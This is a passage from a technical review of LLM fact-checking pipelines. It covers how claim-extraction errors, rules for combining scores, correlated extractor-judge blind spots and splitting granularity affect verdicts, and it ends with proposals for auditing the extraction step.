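Real errors probably cluster, because an extractor that misreads a sentence may distort every claim it takes from that sentence. Suppose that each sentence yields four claims, about as many as a segment in *VetScore*, and that the extractor misreads 1% of sentences and distorts all four claims each time. The error rate per claim is still 1%, but a text with 20 claims has only five sentences, so only 4.9% of such texts contain an error. Those texts have at least four wrong claims each, whereas a text with independent errors would usually have one.

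### Three rules applied to the same judgements

The effect of an error also depends on how the pipeline combines the judgements. Suppose a text states ten facts, nine of them true, and the judge scores every true claim 0.90 and every false claim 0.05. Under the strict rule, the text passes only if every claim scores above 0.5. Hu and colleagues apply the same threshold to the harmonic mean of the scores, which is the number of claims divided by the sum of 1/score.

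| Extraction | Strict rule | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Fail | 0.815 | 0.333 (fail) |
| Drops the false fact | Pass | 0.900 | 0.900 (pass) |
| Makes one true fact false | Fail | 0.730 | 0.205 (fail) |
| Invents one true claim | Fail | 0.823 | 0.354 (fail) |

Dropping the one false fact reverses the verdict under both pass-fail rules but moves the average by less than a tenth. The strict rule is therefore the most vulnerable to a single omission. It is also vulnerable to the judge's mistakes and, if the text is otherwise true, to a single distortion. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of rejecting each true claim, a wholly true text with 20 claims passes only 36% of the time. If the extractor also has a 1% chance of making each claim false, and the judge rejects all such claims, the pass rate falls to 29%.

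These losses are much smaller when there are few claims to combine. *MiniCheck* (2024) applied the strict rule to statements that split into two to four facts, and GPT-4's performance hardly changed.

The harmonic mean resembles the strict rule for short texts but not for long ones. With the scores used here, a text with one false claim fails if it has up to 21 claims but passes if it has 22. An extractor could therefore reverse the verdict by inventing one true claim or splitting one true sentence more finely.

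Unnecessary claims can also distort the average. Zheng and Lee show GPT-4o splitting "Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost in all their international matches" into that same statement, which is false, and "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team", which is true. The strict rule correctly rejects the pair, but the average gives a wholly false sentence a score of 50%.

*VetScore* uses a weighted average in which each claim's weight depends on the harm it could do if it were wrong. A model rates that harm from 1 to 5, and the pipeline raises the rating to the power 2.426. A claim rated 5, such as one about a drug dose, therefore counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. Losing or distorting one such claim during extraction can affect the average more than many errors in background details.

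### When the two stages share a blind spot

The calculations so far assume that the judge's mistakes are independent of the extractor's. This assumption is doubtful if the same model does both jobs, because both stages depend on the same training.

When an extractor silently corrects the errors it recognises, a larger share of the errors left on the list are ones it doesn't recognise. If the search finds no useful evidence and the same model judges those claims from memory, it will probably accept a larger share of them than of a random set of false claims. Measuring *b* on a random set would then make the pipeline look safer than it is.

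Shared blind spots also weaken the safeguard of having a model compare the extracted claims with the source, as when GPT-4o accepted its own "NASA's Curiosity rover". Suppose that two checks each miss a share *α* of errors and that *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*α² + ρ · α · (1 − α)*

With *α* = 0.3, two independent checks would both miss 9% of errors. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both miss 15.3%.

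Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends this to longer series of checks. In the model, each error has its own chance of passing a check, so the errors that survive several checks are mostly the ones that pass easily. Suppose that half the answers are initially wrong, each check misses 30% of errors, the correlation between checks is 0.3, and no check rejects a right answer. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that survived five checks would be wrong. Under the correlated model, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high.

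If some errors pass every check, adding checks stops helping. With half the answers wrong and a tenth of the errors undetectable, about 9% of the accepted answers stay wrong no matter how many checks are added. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't estimate its size in any real pipeline.

No study seems to have directly measured the errors that a claim extractor and a judge share. The nearest evidence comes from *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images and then judged answers without knowing which model had written them. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53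 times as high when it had written the answer itself. At an odds ratio of 2.32, for example, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own.

Even when the model solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer, its new answer matched or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. They compared the accuracy of the answers a judge accepted with the accuracy of all the answers. The improvement was largest when the judge and the model that wrote the answers came from different families, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

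Even different models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or share a developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation (*ρ*) of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, by the standard formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). Replacing the judge with another company's model should reduce the shared errors but won't remove them.

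### How large the effect is in practice

*VetScore* gives the most direct estimate of how much extraction errors change the final score. Its developers rewrote the 11 flawed claim lists in their sample of 120 segments, then ran both versions through the rest of the pipeline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of those 11 segments changed by 0.07 on average (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.118), and only three changed by more than 0.1. Averaged over all 120 segments, the difference was 0.006.

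With about four claims in a segment, changing one judgement would move an unweighted score by about 0.25. An average difference of 0.07 therefore suggests that most corrections didn't change any important judgement. Because the differences are absolute, they don't show whether the flaws raised or lowered scores. The sample contained no omissions or inventions, so the simulation mainly measures the effect of small distortions and poor splitting.

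The choice of extractor can change both a model's score and its rank. Wanner and colleagues scored the same biographies with seven extractors. Six used a language model to split the sentences and gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The seventh used a grammar-based parser called PredPatt and gave 24.1%. The original sentence supported only 86% of its claims, and it produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". ChatGPT also scored higher than GPT-4 with PredPatt, while GPT-4 scored highest with the other six. Not all of the variation is error, because the extractors also split the text to different degrees, producing between 20 and 44 claims per biography.

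Wrong judgements of individual claims don't always carry through to the final verdict. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split rumours from Twitter into parts and gave a model the whole rumour, its parts, the evidence and a label for each part. Replacing human labels with a model's predictions lowered the F1 score from 0.63 to 0.60 when each part came with its own evidence, and from 0.59 to 0.43 when the full evidence followed every part.

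The kind of mistake mattered too. A graph neural network labelled the parts less accurately than the language model Qwen3-14B, but its labels led to a similar final score, 0.58, when each part had its own evidence. The network marked 35% of the parts "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen, and marking a part "unverified" seems to do less harm than giving a wrong answer about it. The comparison is tentative because the network's results varied widely between runs. The model that gave the final verdict could also read the original rumour, unlike a formula that only combines scores, and this may have helped it overcome bad labels.

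*The Warrant Gap* describes a case in which extraction did much more damage. The system divides a statement into who, what, when, where, why and how, then copies a passage from the evidence for each part, so extraction here selects evidence rather than claims. With the model Gemma2-9B, this fixed format cut accuracy on one dataset from 88.7% to 61.1%. Splitting the statements into ordinary atomic claims gave 93.3%, so the drop came from the fixed format rather than from splitting itself.

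Where the format had reduced accuracy, rechecking the verdict against the full statement recovered 53.2% of the loss. A later verifier also reduced the number of cases in which the system had combined passages that didn't belong together. Errors involving the wrong person or property remained because the system had never selected the passage needed to correct them.

That limit applies to a verifier that receives only what the extractor selected. The verifier in *The Warrant Gap* also scans the retrieved documents in three-sentence windows, and it can change a verdict to "supported" if one window strongly supports the full statement. It can therefore sometimes correct a verdict after a failed extraction, but only by returning to the original documents.

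The small average effect in *VetScore* is compatible with the hard limit in *The Warrant Gap*. An average effect is the share of texts with a flaw multiplied by the typical change per flaw, here about 9% times 0.07, so it can be small even if some flaws are impossible to repair. Finding no omissions in 120 segments is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5% of segments. If each such omission removed the only unsupported claim out of four equally weighted ones, the affected segments would go from 0.75 to a perfect score, but the average would rise by only 0.006. A judge that read only the claims could not detect any of the missing errors.

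## When judging an extract beats judging the source

The verifier in *The Warrant Gap* could repair some extraction errors because it went back to the original documents. But experiments with real judges have sometimes favored giving them the source and sometimes an extract. The mathematical argument for skipping extraction and always judging the source is correct, but it describes ideal judges.

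### The argument that extraction can only hurt

Let *Y* be the correct verdict on a text, *X* the source and *Z* the intermediate text. *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the verdict before anyone reads anything, which is 1 bit if pass and fail are equally likely. *H(Y | X)* is the uncertainty that remains after reading the source. The difference is the *mutual information* between the source and the verdict:

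*I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)*

The argument has five steps:

1. The extraction step computes *Z* from *X* alone, perhaps with some randomness.
2. For anyone who already has *X*, *Z* therefore adds nothing about *Y*.
3. It follows that *I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; Z)*. This theorem is the *data-processing inequality*. In words, a text computed from the source alone carries no more information about the truth than the source does.
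4. The best possible judge of the source therefore makes no more mistakes than the best possible judge of the extract.
5. So a pipeline should give its judge the source.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this reasoning to teams of AI agents that pass messages to each other. They also prove the fourth step directly. Anyone who has the source can run the extraction step and then decide exactly as a judge of the extract would. That gives the same error rate, so the best method that starts from the source can't do worse than one that starts from the extract.

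Suppose that half of all texts contain one error, and that a perfect judge always sees it in the source. The source carries 1 bit of information about the correct verdict. If the extractor drops the error from 40% of the flawed texts, its list of claims carries only 0.40 bits, and even a perfect judge who sees only the list gets 20% of all texts wrong.

### Why a real pipeline can escape the argument

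The fifth step assumes that a real judge does as well as the best possible one, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". Suppose a model handles long texts poorly and misjudges 25% of the sources in the example, but judges short lists as well as possible. It will do better with the lists, misjudging 20%, even though they contain less information.

The extractor also has to read the long source, and it may lose track in the same way. Splitting has an advantage because most splitters work on one sentence at a time.

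Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts to answer. With the same number of reasoning tokens, a single model matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. The teams won when the context was heavily damaged by masking or replacing words, according to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026). *PACE* (2026) points out that the argument also depends on the equal budget. A pipeline that makes many calls may win only because it uses more compute.

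The first step of the argument is also false for most extractors, because a language model computes its output from both the source and what it learned in training. If a passage mentions "the court" and the extractor correctly names it, the claim contains information that the source didn't. This helps only a judge that doesn't already have that information. Knowledge from training can also do harm, because the extractor can use it to correct errors in the source without saying so.

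Splitting a source into claims also changes which evidence a search retrieves. When Rajendhran and colleagues searched Google with extracted claims and then with the original sentences, only 17% of the URLs returned for the claims were also returned for the sentences. The inequality applies to two judges with the same evidence, but in practice the judge of the claims may receive a document that the judge of the source does not.

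*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) compares summarising models by the mutual information between source and summary, *I(X; Z)*, and reports differences of up to 5.4 times. This metric does not measure how much information the summary keeps about the verdict. A summary could score well by keeping many irrelevant details and still omit the one false statement.

### Splitting helped a weak judge and often hurt stronger ones

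Early experiments on claim splitting gave conflicting results. One team found that it improved verdicts on WICE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, but MiniCheck's developers found no consistent gain for their judge using the same claims and splitting method. In another study, splitting made ChatGPT more accurate as a judge but GPT-4 less accurate.

In 2024, Hu and colleagues tried to explain the conflict. They compared three splitting methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, with a baseline that searched for evidence and judged the text without splitting it. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and two models built to check text against evidence, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The four datasets contained single claims of about 35 tokens (WICE and ClaimDecomp), ChatGPT answers of 67 tokens (FELM), and Copilot answers of 352 tokens (BingChat).

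The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, so guessing scores 50.

| Texts | Judge | Whole text | VeriScore split | WICE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| | MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
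| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| | MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting improved AlignScore in 11 of 12 comparisons, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weaker judges and tends to hurt stronger ones.

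AlignScore performed poorly even when the answers were split. Given the BingChat answers whole, it accepted only one of the 396, and splitting never raised its score above 56.9%, which is close to chance. On WICE, its best score was still 23 points below MiniCheck's with the whole text. A developer with a weak judge would have gained far more by replacing it than by splitting the answers.

The conclusion also has a statistical weakness, because the study uses the same whole-text scores to rank judges and as the baseline for measuring the effect of splitting. A judge that scored well on whole texts by luck would look strong and would also seem to do worse after splitting. Luck can't explain the large drops on WICE, but it could explain some of the small ones. When Llama-3.1-8B did the splitting on ClaimDecomp, GPT-4o-mini improved slightly with all three methods.

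Splitting also changed how often the judges accepted a text. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of the correct BingChat answers when it read them whole, but only 17% after FActScore split them into an average of 58 claims. MiniCheck's acceptance rate rose from 23% to 87%. Neither change made the judge better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

### Four kinds of splitting error

Hu and colleagues read cases in which the judge was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting, and sorted the errors into four types.

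| Type | Original text | Faulty split |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of context | France cancelled visas and deported Pakistani citizens because of Imran Khan's criticism of Macron | Two claims about the visas and deportations, with no cause |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882 | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" |
| Over-decomposition | An answer about a Russian fighter jet that opens with a disclaimer | "I am an AI language model", among other needless claims |
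| Alteration of meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the IMF | Four claims that neither man founded either institution |

The World Bank example is a silent correction, because the original statement is false and all four extracted claims are true.

Over-decomposition does harm by increasing the number of claims, each of which needs its own search and judgement. It is separate from omission, distortion and invention because every claim in an over-split list can be faithful to the source.

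GPT-4o then labelled a larger set of splits. FActScore's method, which aims for the smallest possible facts, produced far more over-decomposition, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. These frequencies depend on GPT-4o's criteria for a good split. One example in its instructions labels splitting the statement that North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean into three claims as both over-decomposition and a change of meaning, though many readers would accept that split.

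The categories still helped repair the splits. When a model reviewed each split using their definitions, scores rose for all six combinations of splitting method and collection tested with GPT-4o-mini as judge. FActScore's splits gained 9.1 points on FELM and 6.8 on BingChat, while VeriScore's gained about 1 on each. Before the review, only two of the six combinations beat judging the whole text. Afterwards all six did, though by 3 points at most. The reviewing model could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so part of the gain may come from undoing the extraction.

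Review can also make a split worse. In one test in *CREDENCE*, a model that tried to repair its own claims made about 4% of the examples less atomic. In one case, it merged a claim about a vaccine's effect with one about the number of volunteers.

### The trade-off as a formula

Hu and colleagues explain their results as a balance between easier judging and added noise. Let *A(k)* be the judge's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k_o*, and the claims have a lower average complexity, *k_d*. Each search has a chance *e_r* of misleading the judge. Without splitting, accuracy is

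*A(k_o) · (1 − e_r)*

With splitting, it is

*A(k_d) · (1 − E_d) · (1 − E_r)*

where *E_d* is the error added by splitting and *E_r* is the accumulated error from all the searches. Splitting helps if the second expression is larger.

For example, suppose *e_r* and *E_d* are each 5% and *E_r* is 15%. With a weak judge that is 55% accurate on whole texts and 75% accurate on claims, judging claims instead of whole texts raises overall accuracy from 52% to 61%. With a strong judge that is 85% accurate on whole texts and 92% accurate on claims, the same change lowers overall accuracy from 81% to 74%, because the judge's small gain doesn't make up for the errors that extraction adds.

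The formula explains why the same split can help one judge and hurt another, but it can't predict the result for a given pipeline. The team didn't measure *E_d* or *E_r*. The formula assumes that every splitting or search error makes the verdict wrong, although many don't change it. It also leaves out the combining rule, which determines how much one wrong judgement affects the verdict. Short claims can also make better search queries than long sentences, in which case splitting would reduce the search errors.

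### How finely to split

If the formula is right, splitting should become more useful as texts get longer. Hu and colleagues tested this in both directions, with MiniCheck as the judge.

Adding the preceding Wikipedia sentences to the start of each WICE claim lowered accuracy on the whole text from 80.0% to 55.5%, while the three splitting methods scored between 55.6% and 56.5%. Splitting no longer reduced accuracy, but it improved it by at most one percentage point. The test is also flawed, because the longer texts kept their old labels even though nobody had checked whether the evidence supported the added sentences.

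They also shortened the FELM answers. On the full answers, two of the three splitting methods had scored about 2 points higher than judging the whole text. On the short versions, all three scored 1 to 3 points lower. GPT-4o had made the short versions by splitting annotated segments of the answers into claims, so the "whole text" in this test was already an extract.

In the most detailed experiment, GPT-4o was told to split each of 3,000 test texts, made by joining one to nine BingChat sentences, into an exact number of claims. Any splitting made the verdicts on single sentences worse. For longer texts, performance rose and then fell as the number of claims increased, and it always peaked with no more claims than the text had sentences.

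Popular splitters go well beyond that limit. Metropolitansky and Larson counted about 16 sentences per answer in what appears to be the same collection of BingChat answers. VeriScore produced an average of 23 claims per answer, and FActScore produced 58. The limit may not apply to other judges or combining rules, but it fits the poor results for FActScore's splits.

*CREDENCE* reports results for a different judge, a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to compare claims with evidence. The paper's own splitter is designed to preserve names, numbers and reporting verbs. The figures are accuracy percentages.

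| Dataset | Whole claim | CREDENCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

The same judge could therefore do better with one way of splitting a dataset's claims and much worse with another. Most FEVER claims are already simple, so careful splitting hardly changed the result there.

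The 26-point gain on SciFact looks less impressive given that the test had 64 supported claims and 124 refuted ones. Always answering "refuted" would score 66%, which is higher than the judge scored when it read whole claims. *CREDENCE* describes its combining rule first as a majority vote and later as refuting the whole claim if the judge refutes any part. The second rule favours "refuted", the more common answer on SciFact, and could account for part of the gain.

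### Stronger judges

The judges in the 2024 study are now old. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided in a single call whether the reference fully supported, partly supported or didn't support the candidate. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported.

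In one design, the judge split the candidate into claims. In another, it judged the whole candidate against a list of criteria. In a third, it split the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each part. The judge had the complete texts in all three, so the data-processing inequality gives no reason to expect any difference.

The ASQA test used incomplete answers, and the TruthfulQA test used popular misconceptions. Each test also included an equal number of correct answers, copied from the references. Scores are percent accuracy.

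| Test | Judge | Splits the candidate | Judges it whole | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | – |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| | Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 |

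Sonnet 4.6 gained 3 points from splitting the candidate into claims on one test and lost 9.5 on the other, so the task matters as well as the strength of the judge. Claim-by-claim checking is suited to finding contradictions but not omissions. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete when it split the candidate and 87% when it split the reference. Listing the facts that should be present also worked for clinical notes.

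Splitting the reference has an advantage only when incomplete answers count as wrong. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. By those labels, splitting the candidate came first and splitting the reference came last with all three judges tested with every design. The gaps were only one to four answers, but they show that a developer has to decide whether an incomplete answer is wrong before choosing what to split.

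None of this tests a strong judge that receives only the claims. A judge that splits a text into claims itself can look back at the original sentence if a claim is unclear, but the judge in a standard pipeline can't.

### Training a splitter for its judge

If the right size of claim depends on the judge, a developer could train the splitter on the judge's results. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* does this with Llama-3.1-8B. The model first learns from about 13,700 splits by a much larger Llama model. It then practises by reinforcement learning, in which training favours outputs that earn a higher reward. The reward has three parts:

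- **Format:** whether a program can read the list of claims.
- **Verdict:** whether the judge, MiniCheck, reaches the right answer from the claims. The reward is *1 − (p − ℓ)²*, where *p* is the geometric mean of the judge's scores and *ℓ* is 1 for a supported text and 0 for an unsupported one.
- **Quality:** a second model's grades for each claim, including whether the splitter added anything.

The quality reward is needed because the verdict reward alone could encourage the splitter to invent claims. If the splitter recognised a false sentence and added another false claim, the judge's average would fall and the verdict reward would rise.

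The trained splitter averaged an F1 of 71.8% across six test settings, compared with 69.2% for the same model before training, 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt and 65.5% for FActScore's. It slightly beat a 405-billion-parameter model without this training, which scored 71.1%. The trained splitter produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's prompt.

All of the improvement over the untrained model came from the four settings that used biographies, the kind of text in the reinforcement training. On FELM and BingChat, the trained splitter was about 1 point worse. Without the quality reward or the initial training on examples, the model learned to make fewer, coarser claims, and its F1 on FELM fell from 68.6% to 64.9%. The splitter helped another judge, ClearCheck-8B, less reliably, raising its balanced accuracy in four of the six settings.

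The study doesn't include a judge that reads the whole text. The closest comparison comes from Hu and colleagues, whose MiniCheck judge scored 56.8% balanced accuracy on unsplit FELM answers and 52.2% on BingChat. With the trained splitter, MiniCheck scored 56.4% and 55.5%. The experiments differ in their details, but they give little reason to conclude that splitting with a trained splitter is better than judging the whole text.

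### Extracting and judging in one pass

Another approach is to keep the claims but also show the judge the source. Rajendhran and colleagues' VeriFastScore gives one model the whole response together with the search results for all its sentences. The model lists the claims and labels each as supported or unsupported as it goes. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the output of the slower VeriScore pipeline.

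VeriFastScore processes the full response while extracting claims, so it can avoid some mistakes of context. For example, one response said that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim that *navigating* a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms and marked it unsupported. VeriFastScore kept the weather as the cause and marked the claim supported.

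VeriFastScore's and VeriScore's scores had a correlation of 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 chatbots. But VeriFastScore gave the same label to only 66% of VeriScore's claims. It gave a different label to 17.6% and omitted 15%. A manual check of 401 claims found that all had a basis in the response, but it also found missed claims in 29% of the 21 responses.

These comparisons treat VeriScore as correct, so they can't show whether the one-pass system is more accurate. They also don't show that it avoids the usual extraction errors. It learned from VeriScore's output, including the mistakes, and any claim it fails to write down is still left out of the score.

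The clearest benefit is speed. The average time per response fell from about 104 seconds to 23, which is 4.5 times as fast. The study reports 6.6 times, perhaps because it averages the speed-up of each response. Prompting a general model to do the same job worked badly in 2025, when GPT-4o found no claims in about 29% of the responses. A current model might not need the special training.

### Judging documents from summaries

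Search engine evaluation offers a large test of judging from summaries. Researchers compare search engines by rating how relevant each returned document is to the query. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could give these ratings from a summary alone.

The experiments used three public collections with human ratings from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). DL-19 has about 9,200 rated query-document pairs, DL-20 has about 11,300, and RAG-24 has 20,277. GPT-4o summarised each document twice, in about 80 and about 120 tokens, without seeing the query. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B then rated the full documents and both sets of summaries with the same prompt.

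Agreement with the human ratings is weighted kappa, a version of kappa in which larger disagreements count more.

| Collection | Judge reads | GPT-4o: rated 0 | GPT-4o: agreement | Llama: rated 0 | Llama: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-19 | Full document | 46.6% | 0.582 | 46.5% | 0.335 |
| | 120 tokens | 49.7% | 0.574 | 55.2% | 0.350 |
| | 80 tokens | 50.0% | 0.583 | 55.4% | 0.362 |
| DL-20 | Full document | 56.7% | 0.560 | 54.0% | 0.277 |
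| | 120 tokens | 59.8% | 0.562 | 62.7% | 0.313 |
| | 80 tokens | 60.6% | 0.561 | 30.0% | 0.245 |
| RAG-24 | Full document | 21.1% | 0.493 | 21.0% | 0.198 |
| | 120 tokens | 26.2% | 0.497 | 35.9% | 0.247 |
| | 80 tokens | 26.1% | 0.493 | 13.3% | 0.165 |

GPT-4o's agreement with human raters changed by at most 0.008, but GPT-4o judged more documents irrelevant when it read summaries. This brought its totals closer to those of the human raters, who scored 55.0%, 68.3% and 37.3% of the documents in the three collections as 0 (irrelevant).

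Llama was much less stable. On DL-20, it rated 62.7% of the documents irrelevant from the longer summaries and 30.0% from the shorter ones. A 40-token difference shouldn't have such a large effect, especially on documents this short, so the cause may be a fragile judge or a processing fault rather than lost content. Still, in all three collections, Llama agreed with people slightly more often when it read 120-token summaries than when it read full documents. This resembles the gains weak judges get from claim splitting.

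Summaries save little money on short documents. They reduced the judge's total input by about 3% on DL-19 and 7% on DL-20, but by 42% on RAG-24, where the shorter summaries cut the cost of judging with GPT-4o from $35.10 to $22.50. These figures leave out the cost of writing the summaries, so there is a net saving only if several judges reuse the summaries.

### Stable rankings can hide changed verdicts

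Mohtadi and colleagues also used each set of ratings to rank the search systems in DL-19 and DL-20, then compared these rankings with those from human ratings using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For GPT-4o on DL-19, with systems ranked by a standard score for their first ten results, tau was 0.892 with full documents and 0.922 with 80-token summaries. The 37 systems form 666 pairs, so about 36 pairs differed from the human order with full documents and about 26 with summaries.

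Judging from summaries therefore ranked the systems about as well as judging from the full documents. By the same score, though, the top of the ranking matched the human ranking less closely with summaries in both collections. The ranking test covered only the two collections in which the summaries were almost as long as the documents. RAG-24, where the summaries were much shorter than the documents, had no public system results to rank.

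A ranking can survive many wrong verdicts because each system's score is an average. Suppose that 70 of every 100 documents from one search engine are relevant, and 60 of every 100 from another. If a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, it will rate about 66 and 58 relevant. The first engine still wins, although 10 verdicts in every 100 are wrong. In general, if a share *p* of the documents are relevant and the judge reverses a share *f* of its verdicts, the expected score is

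*p · (1 − 2f) + f*

The gap between two engines shrinks to *1 − 2f* times its true size, but the better engine stays ahead on average as long as *f* is below one half. With enough documents, even a poor judge can rank the engines correctly.

The label totals also hide changes, because a document that moves from 0 to 1 cancels one that moves from 1 to 0. With 80-token summaries of RAG-24, GPT-4o's share of 0s rose by 5 points and its share of 3s by 2 points, so at least 7% of the documents, or about 1,400, must have received a different rating. The true number could be much higher, but the study doesn't compare the two ratings document by document.

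Fact-checking needs those individual verdicts, and it depends on different information from relevance judging. Mohtadi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which summaries made crowd workers faster with little loss of accuracy, but those summaries were of the evidence, not of the text being checked. Relevance depends mainly on a document's subject, which a short summary usually keeps. A summary of the Ostrey Bridge passage that left out the length would still show that the passage is relevant to a search for the bridge, but it would also let the passage pass a fact-check, because the checker would not see the length.

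## How to audit the extraction step

Extraction errors can cancel out in a final score, so a developer has to inspect the extraction step itself. This audit can have five parts, each of which detects some errors and misses others.

| Part of the audit | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Store the claims with links to the source | Claims with no passage behind them, and passages with no claim | A claim that links to the right passage but changes its meaning |
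| Check every claim against the source | Distortion and invention | Omission, and claims too vague to expose an error |
| Check every source element against the claims | Omission | Invention |
| Plant known facts and errors | Omission, distortion or silent correction of the planted items | Any kind of error that nobody planted |
| Replace the extraction with a human-made one | Wrong verdicts caused by the extraction | Flaws that don't change a verdict |

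### Store the claims with links to the source

The same extractor can produce different claims on different runs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same responses twice with VeriScore and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. A developer who reruns the extraction to investigate a bad verdict may therefore see a different list from the one the judge received, so the pipeline has to save each list during the original run.

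The extraction step should also save where each claim came from. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that answer financial questions, uses an extractor that records the start and end of the shortest passage stating each claim. The extractor has separate fields for details such as the currency and reporting period, and leaves a field empty if the answer doesn't give that detail. This should make the model less likely to fill gaps from memory.

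With these links, a simple program can find some errors. If the extractor changes the Ostrey Bridge's length from 410 metres to 310, the claim still links to "It is 410 metres long", and the program can flag the mismatch. It can also highlight every passage that no claim links to. Most of these will be headings or opinions, but if one contains a figure, the extractor may have missed a claim. The links don't prove that the source supports a claim, because the extracting model writes them and can attach an invented claim to a passage that looks relevant.

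Zhou and colleagues also recheck every refuted claim against the full answer and withdraw the refutation if the evidence doesn't contradict the answer itself. This keeps the writer from being blamed for the extractor's distortions. But if the extractor silently corrects an error in the answer, the extracted claim is supported and never gets rechecked.

### Check in both directions

Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment test checks whether the source supports each claim, and their element-level coverage test checks whether the claims capture the source's content. An audit needs both, because an extractor can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

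Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, split the output of 27 language models into 70 million claims. To choose an extraction prompt, they had a model rate three candidates on the quality of each claim, from 1 to 5, and on how many relevant claims the prompt missed in each passage of about three sentences. One prompt scored 4.69 for quality and missed 0.25 claims per passage. Another scored 4.58 and missed only 0.06. They chose the first because accurate claims mattered more for their study, which compared the variety of claims that models make. The second would probably be better for a fact-check, since it scored only about 0.1 lower for quality and missed about three quarters fewer claims.

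Some faulty lists pass both checks. For one biography, VeriScore extracted two copies of the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, the second with "an" instead of "a". Both copies are faithful to the source, but the fact counts twice in the score. Amatya and colleagues also had two annotators read 300 extracted items, and both judged that 24 of them weren't claims. VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. An audit should therefore count duplicates and fragments separately.

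### Plant known facts and errors

A developer can plant errors in the source to test the extractor, or in the list of claims to test whoever checks that list.

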